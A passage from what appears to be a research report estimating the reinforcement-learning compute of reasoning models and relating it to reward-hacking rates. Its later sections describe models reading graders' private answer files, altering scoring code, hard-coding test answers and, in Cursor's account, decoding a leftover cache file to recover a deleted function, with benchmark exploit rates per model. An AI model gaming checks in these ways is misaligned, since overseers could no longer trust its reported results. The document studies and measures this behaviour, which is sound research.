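$$U = \frac{9.5 \times 10^{21}}{3.6 \times 10^{23}} \approx 2.6\%$$

Utilization is between about 2% and 7% across the full range for the token count. The top of Denain and Wu's main range doesn't fit this run. With a factor of 8, a utilization of 20% would require attempts averaging about 46,000 tokens, but DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 for most of the run. Denain and Wu's appendix range of 1–10% fits well.

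DeepSeek's description of its software suggests some reasons for such low utilization. The system runs generation, scoring and learning as separate phases, and after most of them it moves the models out of the chips' memory. Generation also can't finish until the longest attempts do, although DeepSeek used a faster decoding method to shorten that wait. By Erdil's calculation, pre-training used about 23% of the chips' 8-bit peak. On the same basis, R1-Zero used about 1.7%, which is below the 5% that Erdil had considered and judged unrealistically low.

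His dollar estimate was much closer than his compute estimate. He put the cost of the R1-Zero stage at around \$1 million, while DeepSeek's table lists \$202,000, so he was off by a factor of five rather than 65. He had assumed 65 times too many tokens but also chips that were about 13 times too efficient, and the two errors mostly canceled. A cost estimate can therefore look roughly right even when the compute estimate behind it is badly wrong.

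The same gap appears in comparisons with pre-training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 4% as many chip-hours as pre-training DeepSeek-V3 but only about 0.3% as many FLOP, so estimates given as a share of pre-training need to state the unit.

DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model rather than from R1-Zero. It fine-tuned the base model on example solutions and ran a stage of reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to generate more training data, fine-tuned the base model again on that data, and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. At R1-Zero's utilization, R1's 41,000 chip-hours amount to about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. This may overstate R1's reinforcement-learning compute, because the first stage affected the final parameters only through the data it supplied. The second stage had 1,700 updates of 512 attempts each, which at 6,000 tokens per attempt comes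 to about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

This revision moves R1 more than two units to the left on the plot of misbehavior against compute. R1 previously had the most reinforcement-learning compute of the three models Epoch AI compared, but it now ranks below Llama-Nemotron Ultra. That order is fairly safe because Nvidia used more than three times as many chip-hours on chips of about the same speed, so it would reverse only if DeepSeek's chips did more than three times as much arithmetic per hour. R1-Zero, which had the highest exploit rate in Thaman's tests, now has one of the better-supported compute figures of any reasoning model.

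### Other open disclosures

The Chinese company MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that it completed a full reinforcement-learning run within three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of about \$0.53 million. Three full weeks would be 258,000 chip-hours, or \$2.05 per chip-hour at that cost. This is close to the usual price, so the reported duration, chip count and cost are consistent. The run took about two and a half times as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's.

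At 5–20% utilization, MiniMax's final run used between $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ and $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. At R1-Zero's 2.6%, it would have used only $2.4 \times 10^{22}$. MiniMax may have achieved higher utilization than DeepSeek because it designed both the model's attention mechanism and the training algorithm for efficiency. But it allowed attempts of up to 40,000 tokens in one version of the model and 80,000 in the other, and very long attempts tend to leave chips idle. A mismatch in numerical precision between the generation and learning software also stopped rewards from rising, but any chip time spent on that problem falls outside the final run.

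A more recent report, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), lists chip-hours for every stage of training a model aimed at Indian languages. The reinforcement-learning run, Evon-RL-Gen, took 763 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, and the released model is the checkpoint from step 40. Supervised fine-tuning took about 17,205 chip-hours, and the main phase of continued pre-training took about 25,147. These figures exclude tests, discarded runs and retries, so they fit the definition of compute as the amount used in the final run.

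H200s have the same peak speed as H100s, so 763 H200-hours at 5% utilization come to about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. That is far closer to the compute for Phi-4-reasoning-plus than to that for R1-Zero. An appendix to the report gives detailed timing and the measured utilization, which a researcher can use instead of the assumed 5%. If more developers published their utilization, most of the uncertainty in chip-hour estimates would disappear.

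### Why similar scores do not mean similar compute

When a developer publishes nothing, a model's benchmark scores are not a reliable basis for estimating its reinforcement-learning compute. The open models show that two models can do equally well in mathematics after different amounts of reinforcement learning, mainly because a model can get much of its ability by training on another model's answers.

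Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on more than 1.4 million examples with answers written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The model performed strongly on a wide range of benchmarks with no reinforcement learning of its own. Someone estimating its reinforcement-learning compute from benchmark scores alone would wrongly infer a large training run.

Llama-Nemotron Ultra was trained both on another model's solutions and with reinforcement learning, so its results help separate the effects of the two. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1 to generate 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, kept those that reached the expected answer, and fine-tuned the model on them along with R1's solutions in programming and science. After this step, the model scored 66.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 76.0%, above R1's 71.5%. Nvidia credits reinforcement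 learning with letting the model surpass R1, and the scores support this. But the model had reached most of its final score before reinforcement learning began, and an outsider could not work out from the scores how many FLOP that step took.

The clearest example comes from two DeepSeek models. Guo and colleagues report scores for Dev3, an intermediate version of R1 that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, most of which were correct solutions from the model that had just finished the first stage of reinforcement learning. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME 2024. R1-Zero had scored 77.9% after 10,400 updates, which used around $10^{22}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Dev3 therefore reached nearly the same score from the same base model without any reinforcement learning applied to its own parameters.

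Differences in efficiency widen the gap further. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. This also makes DeepSeek's R1 a less reliable stand-in for OpenAI's o1 in compute estimates, even though their scores are similar.

A model that scores very well on hard reasoning problems has probably been trained either with reinforcement learning or on the outputs of a model that was. Plotting misbehavior against reinforcement-learning compute requires knowing which, and the score can't show this.

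### The estimates side by side

The figures below use 8 FLOP per parameter per token where the developer disclosed attempts. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, MiniMax-M1 and Evon-RL-Gen, they use chip-hours and assume 5% utilization, with a range of 2–20%. Five percent lies within both of Denain and Wu's ranges and within the range implied for R1-Zero. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the estimate and the upper limit also allow for 8-bit generation. R1's estimate uses R1-Zero's utilization because the same company ran both on the same 512 chips. The lower limit for R1 counts only the second stage.

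Errors in the chip-hour estimates are probably correlated. Denain and Wu treat utilization as a condition of the market at a given time and apply one value to every model in each round of their simulation. If they are right, a wrong value for utilization shifts all the chip-hour estimates up or down together and barely changes their order. It does shift them relative to estimates based on token counts, so a plot should mark which method produced each point.

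| Model | Disclosed quantity | Estimate (FLOP) | Plausible range (FLOP) | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | No reinforcement learning | 0 | None | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90 steps of 512 attempts | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | $2 \times 10^{19}$ to $1 \times 10^{20}$ | Under 0.01% |
| Evon-RL-Gen | 763 H200-hours | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ | $5 \times 10^{19}$ to $6 \times 10^{20}$ | Not estimated (3% of the main continued pre-training phase, in chip-hours) |
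| DeepSeek-R1 | 41,000 H800-hours | $4 \times 10^{21}$ | $1 \times 10^{21}$ to $1 \times 10^{22}$ | About 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 steps of 512 attempts; 101,000 H800-hours | $1 \times 10^{22}$ | $6 \times 10^{21}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ | About 0.3% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | $1 \times 10^{22}$ to $2 \times 10^{23}$ | About 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800s for three weeks | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | $2 \times 10^{22}$ to $2 \times 10^{23}$ | Not estimated |

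## Estimating closed models from ratios and budgets

Outsiders don't have token counts and chip-hours for closed models, including most of those Thaman tested, like the ones DeepSeek and Nvidia published for theirs. They have to estimate compute from ratios between one model and the next, a few remarks about spending, and company-wide figures. A ratio allows a fairly good comparison of two models from the same developer. Comparing a closed model with DeepSeek's or Nvidia's is much harder, and the result can be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

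### The chart behind OpenAI's tenfold figure

The best-known ratio is the tenfold increase in OpenAI's training compute from o1 to o3. It comes from an unexplained chart in the April 2025 livestream that launched o3. The chart plots AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic axis.

Josh You, who analyzed the chart for Epoch AI, read the axis as reinforcement-learning compute. He cited the surprisingly high score of the earliest version of o1, and argued that if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have trained many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pre-training, which would be strange and expensive.

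The written announcement supports this reading. Under a heading about continuing to scale reinforcement learning, OpenAI said it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning".

OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts also have similar slopes, as one would expect if their compute axes measure the same quantity. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the o3 chart with the one OpenAI published for o1 in 2024. In the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in training compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase. In the o3 chart, four tenfold increases raised it from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points each. The match is only rough because the charts use different versions of AIME.

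Several things remain unclear even if You is right:

- OpenAI gave no unit. A tenfold increase in FLOP could be a smaller or larger increase in chip-hours or updates, depending on the chips and the length of the rollouts.
- The count may leave out part of the work, such as generation. If OpenAI counted the same things for both models, the omissions mostly cancel in the ratio, but they don't cancel in an absolute figure.
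- The chart's labels may not match the models that people tested. OpenAI released o1-preview before o1 and later added o1-pro, and it announced o3 months before releasing it.

Rounding also adds some error. If "an order of magnitude" covers anything from five to twenty times, the models are 0.7 to 1.3 units apart on the log10 axis.

### What a ratio fixes

In the notation of the misbehavior plot, the tenfold figure amounts to

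$$\log_{10} C_{\text{o3}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{o1}} = 1$$

This is enough to calculate a slope from the two models alone. If o1 had misbehaved in 2% of runs on some test and o3 in 5%, the slope would be 3 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, whether o1 used $10^{21}$ FLOP or $10^{24}$.

The position matters once the plot includes another developer's model. Llama-Nemotron Ultra is at about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. If o1 used $10^{21}$, both OpenAI models are to its left. If o1 used $10^{22}$, Nvidia's model is between them, and if o1 used $10^{24}$, both are to its right. A line fitted to all three models could slope up in one case and down in another, even with the same misbehavior rates.

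### Anchoring o1 to DeepSeek-R1

To convert the ratio into compute estimates, a researcher needs an absolute value for one of the models. Josh You suggested DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline for o1, because the two had very similar benchmark scores and DeepSeek disclosed far more about its training than OpenAI did. He used the early estimate of $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for R1, which implies $6 \times 10^{24}$ for o3 at the tenfold ratio. DeepSeek's later disclosures lowered the R1 estimate to about $4 \times 10^{21}$, which lowers every estimate based on it by the same factor of 150.

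| Anchor for o1 | o1 (FLOP) | o3 at ten times as much (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, early estimate | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | $6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| R1, revised | $4 \times 10^{21}$ (range $1 \times 10^{21}$ to $1 \times 10^{22}$) | $4 \times 10^{22}$ (range $1 \times 10^{22}$ to $1 \times 10^{23}$) |
| R1-Zero | $1 \times 10^{22}$ (range $6 \times 10^{21}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{22}$) | $1 \times 10^{23}$ (range $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{23}$) |
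| 1% of a $10^{25}$ FLOP pre-training run | $1 \times 10^{23}$ | $1 \times 10^{24}$ |

The last row uses Ord's illustrative assumption that reinforcement learning added 1% to pre-training compute for o1 and 10% for o3. He put pre-training at roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP and wrote that people widely believe o3's reinforcement learning used much less than that. His percentages are not measurements, but they show how far the revised R1 anchor is from what a well-informed outsider considered reasonable.

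There are good objections to the anchor, some of which You raised himself. He thought o1 was probably the larger model because it costs much more to run. With five times as many active parameters, it would need five times the compute for the same rollouts, or 0.7 units. Differences in efficiency could raise or lower the estimate. DeepSeek had less compute and so more reason to use it efficiently, while OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have learned to train them with less compute.

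Distillation is a further problem, and it led Josh You to doubt that the compute figures for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra were informative about o1 or o3. OpenAI built o1 before there were rival reasoning models for it to learn from, so o1 may have had to get more of its ability from reinforcement learning.

The o3 chart gives a reason to doubt the low end of the table. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored 25% on AIME with a thousandth of the final o1's compute. If the final o1 used $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, the early version had used $4 \times 10^{18}$. For a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters, that is enough for about 13 million tokens, or some 3,400 attempts of 4,000 tokens each. R1-Zero's training used that many attempts in seven updates. A model could score 25% so early if fine-tuning had already taught it to reason, or if its first attempts were short,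 but the score is easier to explain if o1 used more compute than R1.

A fair range for o3 is therefore $10^{22}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, with the lower part less likely. This range spans three orders of magnitude, compared with a gap of one between o1 and o3.

### Amodei's dollar figures

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that "spending \$1M instead of \$0.1M is enough to get huge gains". Josh You, who quotes the passage, couldn't tell whether the numbers described particular models or were hypothetical. Amodei knew what Anthropic was spending but presumably had to guess what other companies were.

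At \$2 per chip-hour, a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and 5% utilization, a dollar pays for $9 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Amodei's figures correspond to about $9 \times 10^{21}$ and $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At the price in DeepSeek's table, R1-Zero cost \$202,000 and R1 cost \$82,000, which is close to the range of Amodei's figures. His remark therefore seems to describe the scale of early reasoning models well, although it doesn't give a value for any one of them.

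Amodei also wrote that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. You converted hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, because pre-training DeepSeek-V3 had taken $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and cost about \$6 million. But a dollar pays for much less computation in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. At R1-Zero's rate, \$200 million pays for about $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the amount from You's conversion.

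### xAI's claim about Grok 4

xAI made the boldest public claim about the scale of reinforcement learning in July 2025, when its launch video for Grok 4 included a bar chart of pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute for successive Grok models. According to Ord, who reproduced the chart, it suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training.

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company's written announcement, backs this up in words. It describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with over an order of magnitude more compute "than had been used previously". It doesn't name the earlier model or give a figure in FLOP.

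Sources give different baselines for the factor of ten. Stephanie Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports ten times the reinforcement-learning compute of Grok 3. According to R&D World, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said it was ten times that of any rival model, while Elon Musk spoke of a tenfold increase in training as a whole. Only Palazzolo's version gives a ratio researchers could use, because xAI knew how it had trained Grok 3 but had no way to check OpenAI's private figures.

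An absolute value requires more assumptions. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total training compute at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but cautions that its Grok 4 estimates rest largely on statements from xAI that are "often vague". If reinforcement learning took half of the arithmetic, it used $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. But xAI may have meant that reinforcement learning and pre-training took equal chip time. DeepSeek's chips did about one-thirteenth as much arithmetic per hour in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If the same gap applied to Grok 4 and its pre-training used $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, its reinforcement learning would have used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

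The cluster's size allows a rough check. If every chip had an H100's peak speed, 200,000 of them could perform $5.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in a 30-day month. Reaching $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ would take the whole cluster nearly ten months at 5% utilization, or two and a half months at 20%. The higher estimate is believable only if xAI ran its chips far more efficiently than DeepSeek did. Even the lower estimate puts Grok 4 more than two units to the right of any open model in the previous section's table.

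xAI also reported that new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times more compute-efficient. If so, each FLOP may have trained Grok 4 more than it would have trained Grok 3, and the distance between them on the axis would understate the difference in optimization pressure by up to 0.8 units.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, gave a cleaner comparison. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further for its new coding model than for Composer 1, starting from the same pre-trained model. It also reports that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model.

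The two Composer models share a developer and a base model, and are 1.3 units apart. That makes them a better pair for comparing misbehavior than o1 and o3, about which OpenAI disclosed less. If Cursor had named the base model, the statement about pre-training would also give a minimum for Composer 1.5's post-training compute. That figure would not strictly be a minimum for reinforcement-learning compute, because post-training can include supervised fine-tuning.

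Cursor did name the base of a later model, Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, says the model started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, a post by Creeta on a site for developers, says a launch graphic attributed about 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's own further training. Cursor's text doesn't mention the number, so it deserves some caution.

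If the 85% figure is right, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot. According to Creeta, Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so its pre-training took about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP per trillion tokens. Cursor's training would add $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for every trillion tokens Moonshot used. A researcher who knew Moonshot's token count could calculate Cursor's total, which is an upper limit on Composer 2.5's reinforcement-learning compute because it also includes continued pre-training.

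Cursor also describes misbehavior during training, when Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features that had been removed from working programs. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover a deleted function's signature. Cursor connects such hacks with the large-scale creation of synthetic tasks, and it used 25 times as many of these tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Cursor does not report how often the hacks happened, so the episode can't be plotted.

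### Working down from a budget

When a company discloses nothing about a model, a researcher can start from its total spending and narrow it down:

$$C_{\text{RL}} = \frac{B \times f \times s}{p} \times 3{,}600 \times P \times U$$

Here $B$ is the annual research and development compute budget, $f$ is the fraction spent on final training runs, and $s$ is the share of that fraction spent on reinforcement learning. Dividing the reinforcement-learning spending by the price per chip-hour, $p$, gives chip-hours, which the remaining terms convert into FLOP as before.

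Denain and Wu estimate $f$, the share of research compute spending that went to final runs, at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, another Chinese developer. The MiniMax and Z.ai budgets come from the companies' IPO filings. Treating a whole research budget as training compute would overestimate the final runs by a factor of four to ten.

No comparable source exists for $s$ at OpenAI. Its 2024 budget of about \$5 billion implies roughly \$500 million for final runs. At \$2 per chip-hour and 5% utilization, that would pay for $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP if all of it went to reinforcement learning. A 1% share gives $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and a 10% share gives $4.5 \times 10^{24}$. These totals cover every model that OpenAI released in the period, so o1 accounts for an unknown part of them.

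The reinforcement-learning run for one model can be a small share of a company's spending. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent about \$32 million of its \$141 million budget on final runs. The reinforcement-learning run for MiniMax-M1 cost \$0.53 million, or 1.7% of the spending on final runs. They also estimate that one video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute. A researcher who had only the company's budget could easily have attributed some of the video model's compute to language models.

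An estimate can start from a company's chips instead of its budget. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At peak speed, these could perform $4.4 \times 10^{27}$ operations in a month. The table uses low and high guesses for the remaining inputs.

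| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips used for the run | 1% | 50% |
| Length of the run | 1 month | 6 months |
| Utilization | 2% | 20% |
| Resulting compute (FLOP) | $9 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ |

The two results are 3.5 units apart. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but we can't tell from the disclosure which values are right. The same chips are also used to run experiments and serve users, so the estimate is most useful as an upper bound.

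### Why GPT-5 complicates top-down estimates

Reinforcement-learning compute is harder to estimate from a training budget because its share of the total isn't stable, as OpenAI's 2025 models illustrate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model trained on less compute than its predecessor.

Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with \$20 million of pre-training and \$2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with \$200 million of pre-training and \$2 million of the older kind.

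OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. It therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

If this account is right, total compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while reinforcement-learning compute very likely rose. A plot that used total compute in place of reinforcement-learning compute would probably put the two models in the wrong order. Post-training's share of the total is also a poor substitute, because it can rise when post-training hasn't grown. In Epoch AI's example, the share rises from 1% to 9% although post-training spending stays at \$2 million.

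None of this gives a figure for GPT-5, but Ord estimates one indirectly. On two benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. The gap between o1 and o3 was about the same size, so Ord suggests that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. This is reasonable, but better training tasks or a better base model could produce the same gap. Ord also infers compute from capability, so using the estimate in the misbehavior plot would make the horizontal axis partly a measure of capability.

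### How long the growth can last

Forecasting misbehavior from the plot requires both the slope and a forecast of compute. Josh You extrapolated from the jump in reinforcement-learning compute between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart. He expected that if this compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months from about R1's level, it would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, around fourfold per year.

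You's conclusion depends on the early estimate for R1. Tenfold growth every four months is 3 orders of magnitude per year. The largest runs, which were at about $10^{26}$ FLOP when You wrote, grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, so the gap shrinks by 2.4 orders of magnitude per year. The table compares his starting point with the revised estimate.

| Time per tenfold increase | Catch-up time from $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | Catch-up time from $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP |
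|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 5 months | 15 months | 29 months |

Correcting the starting point by a factor of 150 means that RL compute reaches pre-training scale only about a year later. R1 may also have been the wrong starting point. If xAI's claim is even roughly true, its RL compute had reached pre-training scale by July 2025, well ahead of any of these schedules.

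Josh You had other doubts about his own extrapolation. Suitable problems could run out, training on mathematics and code might not carry over to less clear-cut work, and companies might need many costly experiments for each successful run. He still thought it very likely that o3 was below the ceiling, and that the next few increases in compute could bring rapid improvement.

Ord is more pessimistic about what additional compute can achieve. From OpenAI's charts, he calculates that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Letting a model think longer achieves the same with only 100 times as much compute per answer. Companies could afford the poor return while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the bill. In his example, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised total training cost by about 9%. Once reinforcement learning equals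 pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10}{1 + 1} = 5.5$$

Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had reached that point by November 2025, but thought they were probably close. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an earlier version of the argument, Ord expected one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended. The later paper allows for one or two.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the factor of 10,000 is thin. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers. Slopes also depend on the training algorithm, and in one study of much smaller runs, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, DeepSeek's method of comparing attempts within a group. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI had little reason to optimize this training at the time of o1 and o3, when it used so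 little compute, and that OpenAI has probably improved it since.

Ord's later paper partly resolves the complaint about the axis by including a version of the o1 chart with relative compute labeled. The objection about algorithms is still valid, and I think it applies to misbehavior as much as to performance.

If a better algorithm gets more learning from each FLOP, it may also teach a model more about its graders' flaws, so a slope measured on older models could be wrong for newer ones.

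Ord and You agree that growth in reinforcement-learning compute must slow once it takes up a large part of the training budget. For forecasting misbehavior, that matters more than their disagreement about performance. If the misbehavior rate rises 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, it rises 9 points per year when compute grows tenfold every four months, but only 1.8 points per year when compute grows fourfold each year.

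### Disclosure in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. That assessment doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which came out later. Their developers' own documentation is the place to start for plotting them.

Recent statements about future runs also give no absolute compute figures. In 2026, OpenAI mentioned its "largest planned frontier RL run" without giving the run's size. Cursor said in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using "10x more total compute", but it did not give the baseline, and the figure includes pre-training as well as RL.

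A developer could fix most of this without revealing its methods. One absolute number on the axis of the o3 chart, with a note on what it counts, would have placed both o1 and o3. For a new model, a usable disclosure would include:

- the FLOP used in the final reinforcement-learning run, to one significant figure, or else the chip type, chip-hours, numerical precision and measured utilization
- whether that figure includes generation, discarded rollouts, graders and reference models
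- the released version it applies to, and any earlier reinforcement learning that the version inherited
- the number of updates and of distinct tasks, and the average rollout length
- how much of the run was safety training, if the developer can separate it
- whether the model also trained on the outputs of another reasoning model, and which one

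## How misbehavior is measured across models

The vertical axis of the plot shows the misbehavior rate, the share of test runs in which a model shows a specified unwanted behavior:

$$m = \frac{\text{runs in which the detector finds the behavior}}{\text{runs counted}}$$

Outsiders can measure a model's rate of misbehavior because they need access only to the finished model. But the measured rate depends on what counts as misbehavior, which tasks the model attempts, what tools and instructions it gets, how the tester detects misbehavior, and which runs are included in the denominator.

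### One model, many rates

Suppose a tester runs a model 200 times on the log-search task described earlier, with the grader's answer file in the task folder. The model opens the file in 16 runs, then copies the answers in 10 of them and searches the log anyway in the other 6. In 4 more runs it never finds the file and invents the identifiers. Another 40 runs hit the time limit before the model gives an answer.

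| What the tester changes | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: copied answers, out of all runs | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Behavior: inventing identifiers also counts | 14 of 200 | 7% |
| Task: a log ten times larger, so honest work takes longer | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Prompt: an added instruction to use only the log | 3 of 200 | 1.5% |
| Detector: a rule that flags every run that opens the file | 16 of 200 | 8% |
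| Detector: a check of the final answers, which are correct when copied | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Denominator: only runs that finished | 10 of 160 | 6.3% |
| Denominator: only runs in which the model opened the file | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |

These counts are invented, but instructions have large effects in real tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns small grid puzzles into text for language models. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 when it wasn't told the goal. When the prompt told it to complete laps, the score rose to 21.96, out of a maximum of about 45.

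### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark is the most useful source of rates for the plot because it put 13 models from four developers through the same tasks with the same software. The tasks fall into four families of six steps each:

- In the data-pipeline tasks, the model cleans event records and trains a small predictive model on them.
- In log forensics, it traces a fault through a service log and writes a fix.
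- In performance optimization, it speeds up a program.
- In reconstruction, it rebuilds a dataset from fragments spread over many files.

The model gets a command shell, a Python interpreter, access to files and 15 minutes per task, but no internet connection. Its instructions don't mention evaluation or oversight. Software checks a log of every command and file access against fixed rules. It flags a run if the model reads the grader's private files, alters the code that measures its results, or fabricates intermediate files to skip work. It also looks for attempts to exploit weak format checks, hard-code answers to visible tests or disrupt the grading. A separate program checks whether the output is correct, so a run can be flagged as an exploit even if its output is correct.

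Thaman reports these exploit rates, in percent:

| Model | Data pipeline | Log forensics | Performance | Reconstruction | Overall | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
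| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 4.5 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 5.2 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
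| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 12.1 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Success rates alone would not show these differences. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of its tasks and o3 solved 87.9%, but o3 exploited the environment in more than a tenth of its runs.

The harder variants have more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but offer the same shortcuts. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. Every model's cheating rate rose, while the order of the models stayed almost the same. The rates for the two Claude 4.5 models rose from zero. Neither of these two increases is statistically significant by itself, as Thaman acknowledges, but all 13 rates would be unlikely to rise by chance. Thaman attributes the rise to models turning to shortcuts when honest work becomes long compared with cheating.

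Hardening the environment by removing opportunities for exploits cut the average misbehavior rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Applied alone, protecting the grader's files and tightening its format checks lowered the rate to 3.8%, removing stray files to 4.1%, verifying each step to 4.4%, and randomizing intermediate outputs to 5.2%. The models were the same throughout, so a misbehavior rate depends on the environment as well as the model. Thaman argues that the unhardened version matches common practice, since SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, also keeps test files where the model can read them.

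### V3 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are the most relevant pair for the hypothesis because they share an architecture and pre-training. R1-Zero has the higher rate of misbehavior in every family, and the overall gap is 13.3 percentage points.

But the two models differ in all of their post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, which V3 had and R1-Zero didn't. R1-Zero may exploit graders because reinforcement learning taught it to, or because it never learned the habits that restrain V3. Reinforcement learning also influenced V3 somewhat, indirectly, through its teacher, R1. Thaman calls the comparison observational and doesn't claim that it isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

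Running the benchmark on DeepSeek-R1, which had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, would help test whether the lack of supervised fine-tuning explains how often R1-Zero exploits tasks. If R1 exploited tasks about as often, that explanation would be less likely.

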